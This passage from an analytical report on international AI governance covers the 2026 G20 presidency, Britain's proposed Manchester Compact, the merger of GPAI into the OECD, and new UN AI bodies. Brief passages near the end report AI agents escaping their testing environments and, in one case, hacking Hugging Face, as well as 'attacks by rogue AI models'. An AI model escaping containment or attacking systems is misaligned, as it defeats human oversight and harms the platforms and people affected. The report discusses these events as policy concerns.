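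There is a respectable case for the cuts. The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* recommended merging or closing working groups that do not deal with pressing economic problems, and concentrating most work in the finance track. It also called for the G20's stated outcomes to reflect progress and not "opaque recycled text". South Africa's own review had also criticised the crowded agenda. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing alongside Sidiropoulos, accepted that the administration might be right about focus, but expected other members to wonder whether Washington wanted to work with them or impose its own views.

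The treatment of South Africa is much harder to defend as a way of focusing the G20. Rubio announced that the United States would not invite South Africa, and the country was absent from the first sherpas' meeting. In April 2026 its finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, was in Washington for the World Bank and International Monetary Fund spring meetings, but the United States would not accredit his delegation for the G20 session. He described 2026 as "a holiday from the G20". France objected that South Africa is a full member. Rubio invited Poland to take its "rightful place" in the group.

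South Africa was the outgoing host, so its exclusion also removed one of the troika's three members. Sidiropoulos warned that the exclusion sets a precedent for later presidencies. A host could not easily exclude a member from an organisation with written membership rules, but the G20 has none, so its members could do little except protest.

AI became more prominent in the G20 after the reorganisation. Under South Africa's presidency it had one task force among many groups, whereas under the American presidency it is central to one of three themes and one of four working groups. The Innovation Working Group was asked to find principles that "promote innovation in AI and other emerging technologies" and leave policy to sovereign governments.

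### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The working group's results came at a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to a Reuters story cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

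The ministers adopted three texts. Their main statement covers six subjects, from AI in public services to supply chains. The second, the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), lists 24 aims for policy on new technology in general. Under these aims, governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle, and weigh the cost of delaying a useful technology.

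The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the principles as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. The published text contains no such call. The closest passage calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", then immediately allows them to take part in international discussions. A government could set up an AI regulator without departing from the text. If the United States did initially demand that members avoid new regulators, it accepted a weaker agreement.

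The third text, the AI Prosperity Objectives, deals with skills and work. In it, the G20 (2026) sets out nine things that members "will seek to" do:

1. develop AI qualifications and training programmes;
2. spread a basic understanding of AI across the workforce;
3. invest in apprenticeships and on-the-job training;
4. give students practical experience, including access to powerful computers;
5. teach AI in schools and train the teachers;
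6. support retraining throughout working life, in the public sector too;
7. open routes into AI jobs for people starting their careers, in some cases with a promise of employment;
8. encourage governments to share information voluntarily about changes in jobs;
9. promote clear communication about the use of AI at work.

Most of these are sensible, and some are more specific than anything on AI in the Johannesburg declaration. But they have no targets, dates or funding. Governments leave much of the practical support to companies, universities and research institutions, which can back the objectives through a voluntary "AI Prosperity Compact". The eighth aim comes closest to a reporting requirement, but it covers labour markets in general rather than what each government has done about the other eight. The ministers also present AI almost entirely as a source of better jobs, mentioning "AI-driven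 transitions" but not unemployment.

The Objectives cover one subject, so a fair comparison with Johannesburg has to take in all three Chapel Hill texts.

| | Johannesburg, November 2025 | Chapel Hill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 AI principles | "Reaffirm" | "Acknowledge" |
| Rights | Protection of human rights | "Respect for fundamental freedoms" |
| Human oversight and bias | Both "must be addressed" | Neither mentioned |
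| Regulation | One of the matters to address | Existing rules first, new rules for gaps |
| United Nations | A recognised role in AI cooperation | Not mentioned |
| Poorer countries | AI for Africa; computing power, data and training | Help with intellectual property rules; voluntary partnerships |
| Work and skills | Training, mainly in Africa | Nine aims for all members |

The G20 (2026) main statement keeps privacy, data protection and "trustworthy" AI from the Johannesburg list, and also calls for "transparent institutional accountability" in public services. Most of what disappeared was the language of rights and control, along with references to the UN and Africa. The wording on the 2019 principles also weakened, from reaffirming them to acknowledging them.

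Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 country had endorsed the guidelines, but all three texts were issued in the name of "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", careful wording in a year when the host was keeping one member out.

### Decline or achievement

Lutnick called the outcome "a historic moment of unity" and said that consensus in the G20 was "no small feat", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). As host, he had an interest in praising the outcome, but his praise had some basis. China and Russia backed the text, and Bloomberg called it a rare sign of cooperation at a time of intense competition over AI. The Washington Examiner, in *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presented the outcome as the start of an American answer to a new AI organisation that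 China had launched in July.

In the same week, China accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported. China was therefore willing to dissent in front of an American host when a text affected its interests. Its agreement at Chapel Hill suggests that the innovation texts did not affect them. Every large economy already wants more AI training and faster adoption, and China and Russia can easily support a line protecting national sovereignty.

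The New Delhi AI summit in February had produced much the same bargain. Washington has now endorsed multilateral texts on AI twice in one year, a real change from Paris and Johannesburg, but both times the texts left out the subjects it disliked.

The G20 is still active on AI. Ministers met and produced new texts, and the largest powers signed up to them. Those who see decline can point to the boycott, the exclusion of a member and the shorter list of concerns, and French President Emmanuel Macron told the Johannesburg summit that the G20 "may be coming to the end of a cycle". The shorter list is a loss, but it should not be exaggerated, because the Johannesburg leaders had named the dangers of AI without deciding to do anything about them.

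G20 finance ministers also discussed the risks of AI when they met in North Carolina, just before the Chapel Hill session ended. They supported investment in AI but stressed the need to manage its risks to the financial system, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, had told them that AI-driven cyberattacks were the most immediate threat to stability. The finance track has its own experts and standing contacts, and it is less exposed to the host's political preferences. But it deals with banks and markets, and nobody there is responsible for bias in hiring software or for models that escape human control.

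After Chapel Hill, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said that governments should also work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models, a subject left out of the consensus. She added that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption at their summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a preview from Global Governance Media, lists AI among the summit's subjects. A text that leaders adopt carries more weight than one from ministers. As Stan points out, the G20 cannot compel anybody, but governments cite its wording when they act at home.

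### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to move the group back towards AI safety. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker". Burnham gave the details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

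*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

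Burnham sees the issue as urgent because AI systems might come to improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He read the committee parts of a letter in which the institute warned, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister calls the four principles the start of a conversation and says that Britain has no "monopoly on the wisdom". He deliberately borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump so that everyone would be "talking the same language".

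The Compact would restore human oversight to the G20's agenda and set higher expectations for companies than the Johannesburg declaration did. It need not contradict what ministers agreed at Chapel Hill, because the Carolina Principles allow new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. Britain could argue that self-improving AI is such a problem, but Washington may not accept this argument, since its officials have spent two years opposing global rules.

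The Greek news site Enikos, in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), draws on reporting by Politico and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles to the plan. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which would be different from a G20 agreement. If Britain seeks every member's consent, the United States or China can weaken the text until it resembles the one from Chapel Hill. Britain can keep the four guardrails by gathering only willing countries, but this would create a minilateral group, possibly without the countries that build the most advanced models.

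Britain will put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. A long negotiation could therefore delay British rules as well as international ones.

The order of G20 hosts helps Burnham somewhat. South Korea, which takes over from Britain in 2028, co-chaired the 2024 Seoul AI summit with it, and that summit's main promise lapsed under the next host. This time the two governments would hold consecutive presidencies, with South Africa participating again and the United States still in the troika as the previous host.

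## The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD

Unlike the AI summits and the G20, which have no permanent staff to follow up on past commitments, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has had a secretariat at the OECD in Paris since its launch in 2020. Its members still disagreed about funding, control and purpose. In July 2024 they merged it with the OECD's own AI work. GPAI is the only one of the five forums that no longer exists as a separate body. Whether this is a loss depends on what happened to its tasks.

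### A climate panel for AI

French President Emmanuel Macron proposed the body in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. Canada held the G7 presidency that year, and its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, took up the idea. In June the two leaders announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and in December Trudeau and ministers from both countries presented its mandate. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists assess climate research so that governments can work from the same facts. Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the AI panel would "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports at its members' request.

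The United States was the only G7 country to stay out. The first Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hold back American innovation, although the panel would have had no power over governments or companies. France's digital minister, Cédric O, warned Washington that its absence would help China, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020).

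Washington joined the partnership in May 2020 and gave China as its main reason. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance, and that democracies needed shared principles to respond. He had also secured a limit on the partnership's role, saying it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body" in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), an Associated Press story. In 2026, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. Washington's terms have changed less than its attendance record suggests, since in both years it accepted cooperation that left policy to national governments.

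GPAI started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members: the European Union and 14 countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore. According to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, a centre in Montreal took charge of two of its four subjects, responsible AI and data governance. A centre in Paris took the other two, the future of work and the commercial use of AI. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined within six months, bringing the total to 19, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, including Argentina and Senegal, but China never joined.

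### Why the partnership struggled

Andrew Wyckoff, a former senior OECD official, gives the most detailed explanation of GPAI's problems in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). He blames GPAI's structure, its budget and confusion about its mission.

The structure left Canada and France in control. Wyckoff writes that the two founders found the OECD's legal and administrative help convenient but wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Their centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw the working groups and brought the experts together, so other members felt that the partnership did not belong to them. Formal power was shared more widely. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* describes an elected Steering Committee of five governments and six non-government representatives, which developed the work plans. But the committee depended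 heavily on the two centres, which carried out most of the work it planned.

GPAI was short of money from the beginning. To attract members, its promoters implied that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, meaning staff time or services instead of cash. Governments also find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's research centre. Wyckoff says the uncertainty over funding caused frequent staff turnover and slowed the work. At the launch, Canada had promised up to C$15 million over five years, but the other 14 members' contributions were still unknown. Members later paid EUR 54,000 each a year towards the secretariat, which would have raised less than EUR 1.6 million a year even if all 29 had paid. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

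In his view, the most serious problem was the disagreement over GPAI's mission. Many experts joined because they expected to recommend policies. The United States and some large European countries insisted that officials would make policy elsewhere, such as at the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should build practical tools to help carry it out. The experts became frustrated and produced few useful results.

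Statements from the time support this part of the account. The founders promised analysis to guide policy, while Kratsios said GPAI would not make policy. The two positions were compatible in principle, since the IPCC informs governments without telling them what to do. GPAI's members could have agreed on a similar role but seem never to have settled the question.

Wyckoff was not a neutral observer, however. He directed the OECD's science and technology directorate from July 2009 to July 2023, according to Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023), and his CV lists GPAI among the bodies the directorate hosted. He also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI. These roles gave him a close view of GPAI's staffing and money problems, but also reasons to regard the OECD as the solution. The essay on networks, which he wrote with Kerry and colleagues, also favors existing institutions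 over new ones, but it isn't independent support for his view because he co-wrote it.

Wyckoff's past role matters most for his claim that the OECD "filled the vacuum" GPAI left. The OECD had already set up a network of AI experts by the time GPAI opened, so the OECD itself caused some of the duplication that the merger later removed. Wyckoff also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early. He says the partnership dropped the word "panel" because the United States joined and disliked the association with climate change. But the Government of Canada (2019) was already using the name Global Partnership on AI in September 2019, eight months before the United States joined. The United States may have asked for the new name during negotiations, but its membership did not cause the change.

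The people who did GPAI's practical work describe it more favourably. *About us*, from the Montreal centre CEIMIA, lists 17 current projects and $7 million invested, although these figures do not show whether governments used the results. In CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), its executive director, Sophie Fallaha, calls the workshops where experts and officials choose projects "an incredible source of material", but her centre organises them and has an obvious interest in their success. Even so, insiders do not seem to dispute that the old arrangement was inefficient. In the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI*, participants in the partnership call the merger "a big step forward" and recall that GPAI and the OECD had been "working separately".

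### The July 2024 merger

Canada, France and the OECD had agreed that the OECD would host GPAI's secretariat until the end of 2023. When members failed to agree on new terms, they extended the arrangement by six months and asked a working group, which initially had 18 members, to find a lasting solution. In March 2024 the group said GPAI could either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger.

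The role of the national centres, which by then included one in Tokyo, was sensitive. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the plan on condition that the text clarified what the centres would do. One member then asked for more precise wording on equal standing and control of the budget. The Council approved the final version on 26 June. Ministers then had two days to comment, and silence counted as approval. Macron and Trudeau had discussed GPAI privately at that month's G7 summit, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024). Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July, and GPAI stopped updating its own website.

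The GPAI merger plan set up four bodies:

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers from all members | Gives general direction and endorses results, normally once a year |
| Plenary | Officials from all members, with outside groups as observers | Decides on the work programme, budget, publications and new members |
| Steering Group | Some governments, the EU, business, unions, campaigners and the centres | Prepares proposals, about once a month, but cannot take decisions |
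| Expert community | Specialists whom members nominate or the secretariat invites | Advises governments and carries out projects in working groups |

The expert community, which combines GPAI's experts with the OECD's network, now has over 500 members. Experts, companies and campaigners can speak in the Plenary, but only governments decide. The Plenary must also approve any document by consensus before it appears under the GPAI name, so a single government can block an expert report. The International AI Safety Report is more independent, because the researchers who write it control its content.

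The merger gave 44 countries equal standing: the OECD's 38 members and six others. Under the plan, all members have the same rights in every discussion and decision. The OECD was also preparing to let citizens of all member countries apply for jobs in the secretariat. The choice of chairs has reflected this equality. India and Singapore, which are outside the OECD, have each shared the role with an OECD member, India with Slovakia after the merger and Singapore with South Korea for the 2026 Council.

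The members' equality does not extend to the overall budget. All members approve GPAI's spending plan, but it then becomes part of the OECD budget, which only OECD members adopt. The eight GPAI members now outside the OECD together owe EUR 160,000 a year, so the partnership depends almost entirely on the OECD's core budget and the governments that finance it. GPAI's funding is more reliable than before, but any serious cut to the OECD's budget would also affect GPAI.

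The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo lost their central position in the partnership, which Canada and France had designed for the Montreal and Paris centres. All three have seats in the Steering Group and observe the Plenary, and their own governments still fund them. They can propose work for the main programme or run separate "GPAI Associated Projects", which receive no money from the partnership's budget. Members have three weeks to comment on a proposal to use that label. Experts can still pursue their own ideas through these projects, but the results lack the authority of a publication that all governments have approved.

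### New members and current work

The Plenary first met in the autumn of 2024. According to Le Peuch (2026), in *CEIMIA in Action*, a year later it discussed computing capacity, ways of measuring AI, and AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Ministers met on 20 February 2026 during the New Delhi AI summit and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the European Union.

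The increase from 29 members to 47 is less impressive than it looks, because the merger itself added only OECD members that had not previously joined GPAI. The two countries that have joined since are both wealthy, although ministers promised at the time of the merger "a particular focus on low and middle-income countries", as quoted by ITU. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that "Africa is a focus", but Senegal is still the only African member. The annual fee is unlikely to stop most governments from joining, but poorer ones may find it harder to nominate qualified experts.

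Saudi Arabia's admission also raises a question about GPAI's standards. Under the conditions in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a new member must have promoted responsible AI "grounded in human rights" at home and abroad. Human rights organisations have long objected to the Saudi government's surveillance and treatment of critics. The co-chairs did not explain in their summary of the meeting how members had judged the application. Admitting Saudi Arabia may give members some influence over its AI policies, but it makes GPAI harder to describe as the group of like-minded democracies that the United States joined in 2020.

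Ministers in New Delhi discussed practical priorities. According to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), the secretariat is expanding its database of national AI policies and collecting new data on computing capacity and investment. It is also studying AI agents and the use of AI in farming, and revising the reporting system that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima Process. GPAI is helping to build the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools announced at the New Delhi summit. The summit has no permanent staff of its own, so some of its follow-up work now falls to GPAI, which does.

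The secretariat was also developing an AI Policy Toolkit with countries and organisations outside the partnership. Governments can use it to review their policies, identify gaps and find examples from elsewhere. The toolkit could help poorer countries more than formal membership would, because they can use it without paying a fee or going through an admission process.

The three centres support nine associated projects this year, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One has experts mentor teams that want to expand responsible AI products, another helps public bodies share data safely, and a third aims to produce data and models for languages and cultures that existing AI serves poorly. The projects are modest and useful, and closer to the American idea of GPAI in 2020 than to a climate panel.

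The centres are also seeking partners outside GPAI. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported the Montreal centre's work on making national AI rules compatible. In January 2026 the centres took part in a workshop to plan a UN network for building AI skills. About 170 people attended the centres' 2025 workshop in Tokyo, but the next one, in Brazil in May 2026, drew 75 people from more than fifteen countries. The change of location could explain much of the difference.

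### Absorption, repair or decline

The OECD absorbed GPAI, taking over its staff, members and much of its work. Science|Business described GPAI as "just another programme at the OECD", though one that gives countries outside the organisation a say in policy. One OECD division now manages the partnership, its experts and the OECD's AI policy website, according to SCAI's profile of the division's head, *Karine Perset* (2025).

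The merger also fixed the first two weaknesses that Wyckoff identified. No pair of countries controls the core work, and the secretariat no longer depends on a hosting agreement that members must renegotiate. It only partly fixed the third. Experts now have a formal route to the officials who make policy, but governments decide what the partnership publishes.

GPAI's founders wanted it to produce a shared scientific assessment of AI, but that work has moved elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, the partnership's best-known recruit in 2020, co-chaired its working group on responsible AI. He later led the International AI Safety Report outside GPAI, and that report is much closer to what Macron and Trudeau proposed in 2018. Governments have since created a scientific panel at the United Nations. GPAI's practical work has stayed at the OECD.

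Decline is harder to show. Members have stayed, including the United States, and the partnership has a full work programme. But its ministers have agreed on fewer texts. Under the merger plan, they were to issue a statement or declaration every year, but their 2026 meeting produced only a summary by its chairs. The co-chairs mentioned only the ministerial declarations of 2024, so ministers appear to have adopted nothing in 2025. If the next Council also fails to agree on a text, the case for political decline will be stronger, even if the staff remain busy.

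### The OECD's own AI work

The OECD's experts and staff have published a great deal in 2025 and 2026. *Governing with agentic AI* covers AI agents in public services, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* covers better testing. They also work with governments outside the membership, and *From dialogue to delivery* deals with Southeast Asia. According to OECD statistics, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Few governments could collect comparable figures for so many countries on their own.

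The OECD's work on AI has not stalled, and some of the new work also follows up on earlier promises. The OECD has put online an index of how far countries have implemented its AI principles, and it has published early findings from the second version of the Hiroshima reporting system. According to *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, it is also preparing an online tool for small businesses to check whether they are ready to adopt AI.

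The OECD's member governments have been less active. They last amended the AI principles in May 2024. A gap of two and a half years is not unusual, since the first amendment came more than four years after the principles were adopted. But AI was not prominent when OECD ministers met in June 2026. The agenda (OECD, 2026) was mainly about industrial policy, and only one of the six working sessions dealt with digital and emerging technologies. Even that session was about how governments could promote them.

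The response to recent incidents, in which AI agents from several large companies escaped their testing environments, shows the difference between research and political decisions. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's website on 4 December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé argue that governments should make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm can spread and keep policies easy to change, without waiting until they can estimate the probability of such events.

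This advice is helpful and came quickly, but it came with a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or their members. The OECD principles already cover shutting down a harmful system, so another general principle would add little unless governments also agreed on specific measures, such as rules on when a company must tell other countries that an agent has escaped.

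## UNESCO and the new United Nations bodies

The OECD, which has absorbed GPAI, works mainly for its wealthy members. UNESCO includes almost every country and does much of its AI work with individual governments. The United States will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Elsewhere in the UN system, governments have created two new AI bodies since 2025, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue open to every country. Their creation is some evidence against a general decline in multilateral AI forums.

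### How UNESCO's advice reaches governments

UNESCO cannot make governments follow its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, so it helps them apply it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for this, the Readiness Assessment Methodology and the Ethical Impact Assessment.

The readiness assessment covers a whole country. UNESCO and national experts work through a long list of questions about laws, social and cultural conditions, the economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. They then write a report on the gaps, which the government can use to draft an AI strategy. The impact assessment covers a single AI system. For example, officials considering software to allocate welfare benefits can use it to identify whom the software might harm before they sign a contract.

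UNESCO also sends experts to advise ministries. Ministers and specialists compare experiences at the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which has met in the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand.

Most of this work involves one government at a time, so disputes between large powers do less damage to it than to a summit declaration. A country's readiness assessment does not need other members' approval, but those members also cannot require the government to act on the results.

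### The American withdrawal

The Trump administration announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO, which it had rejoined two years earlier. According to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, the White House accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and called the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which guide much of UNESCO's work, a "globalist, ideological agenda". It also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member state, but did not cite AI as a reason for leaving.

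Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general at the time, said the American decision to withdraw contradicted the principles of multilateralism. She denied that UNESCO was anti-Israel and pointed to its work on Holocaust education. She said UNESCO had expected the withdrawal and had found other donors to offset falling American contributions.

Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded Azoulay in November 2025. It is unclear whether the AI programme has gained or lost money, staff or influence under him. The United States remains a member until the end of December 2026, so it is too early to attribute any change to its departure. Azoulay's assurance about money doesn't rule out cuts to the AI programme, because UNESCO's total income could hold steady while one programme shrinks.

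UNESCO has at least gained a role in the new UN dialogue on AI, whose secretariat it coordinates with ITU. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres thanked both agencies for this work (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

When the United States leaves UNESCO, it will lose its vote on the organization's budget and on any revision of the AI Recommendation. The remaining member states can agree on an AI standard without it, as they did in 2021, when it was also not a member. Getting the largest AI companies to follow such a standard is harder, since most of them are American.

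### What the General Assembly created

In September 2024 a group of experts advising Guterres recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Later that month, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, to create both. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a vote, adopted the negotiated terms by consensus on 26 August 2025.

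The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, based on existing research, and can add shorter briefs. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but not which laws to pass.

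The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. They discuss safety, human rights, open-source software and support for countries that lack computing power and skills. The meeting produces a summary written by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, rather than a negotiated declaration.

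The Assembly also excluded military AI from both bodies' mandates and gave them no budget of their own. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to contribute. It can reconsider their future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

These limits helped make consensus possible. Developing countries in the Group of 77 and China said they had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Many of them wanted governments to have more say over the panel, while Western countries wanted independent experts to run it. CSIS calls the compromise a "minimum common denominator".

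### The American case against UN governance of AI

The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it could have demanded one. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against that text.

A month later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day, the United States stayed away from the UN's formal launch of the Dialogue, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

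CSIS traces the American position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The AI Action Plan says that international bodies tend to favour "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence in them is growing. The administration would rather other countries bought American technology, and adopted the standards that come with it, than negotiate common standards. It is also sceptical of the dangers that might justify global rules. Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation".

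The General Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the panel. Guterres had selected the 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This time the United States asked for a recorded vote and raised a new objection. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

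The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The vote left the United States isolated but did not show universal enthusiasm, since 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

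The charge of overreach doesn't fit the mandate that the Assembly approved, because the panel cannot prescribe policy and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Washington has more reason to worry about what might come next. In the February debate, the Group of 77 and China repeated its call for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. In 2027 the Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. A government that opposes any global rules has reason to object before governments reach such understandings.

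CSIS argues that the American rejection also leaves a gap in leadership that China seems ready to fill, which is what Washington says it wants to prevent. China presents the UN as the proper place to govern AI and uses debates there to attack American restrictions on technology exports. It has told developing countries that governance should not become a game for "the club of wealthy nations".

### The panel's first report

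The panel had less than five months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) and finished it in time for the Geneva meeting. Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chaired the panel. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including the many whose countries do not develop advanced AI.

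The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it. The panel also found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines around the world, according to UN India's *AI explained*. They are fragmented and inconsistent, and people rarely test whether they work. Companies themselves carry out many of the safety assessments of their products. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the panel found no robust way to evaluate AI agents and documented the spread of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

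With 40 frameworks already counted, a shortage of principles is probably not the main problem. The panel's call for stronger independent evaluation is more useful than a call for more principles, because evaluation would show which frameworks are worth keeping.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not explained how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Without that explanation, they say, the panel is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups in the field. Britain had raised a similar concern in February, when it urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, which offers some protection. But governments can nominate candidates and the Assembly has the final say on appointments, so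 readers have good reason to ask how the panel resists political pressure.

The short briefs have let the panel react faster than an annual report would. In September 2026 it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a November brief on building AI capacity, it recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages.

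### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations" were taking part, but the co-chairs later counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts of participants range from 2,200 (the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*) to more than 4,200 (EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026). The co-chairs' count of countries is well above the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although sending a delegation commits a government to less than endorsing a text does.

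Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because nearly 100 countries had already endorsed at least one AI summit declaration and the UN has only 193 members. He may have meant a narrower set of talks. Still, the Dialogue clearly reached dozens of governments that don't belong to the OECD, the G20 or GPAI.

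The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates agreed that AI could help development if countries build the capacity to use it, and that many lack the infrastructure, data and skills to do so. Protecting children was another common theme. In Geneva, Guterres had proposed that companies pledge to test any AI system that children can use, prevent it from producing sexual images of children and make it direct a child in distress to human help.

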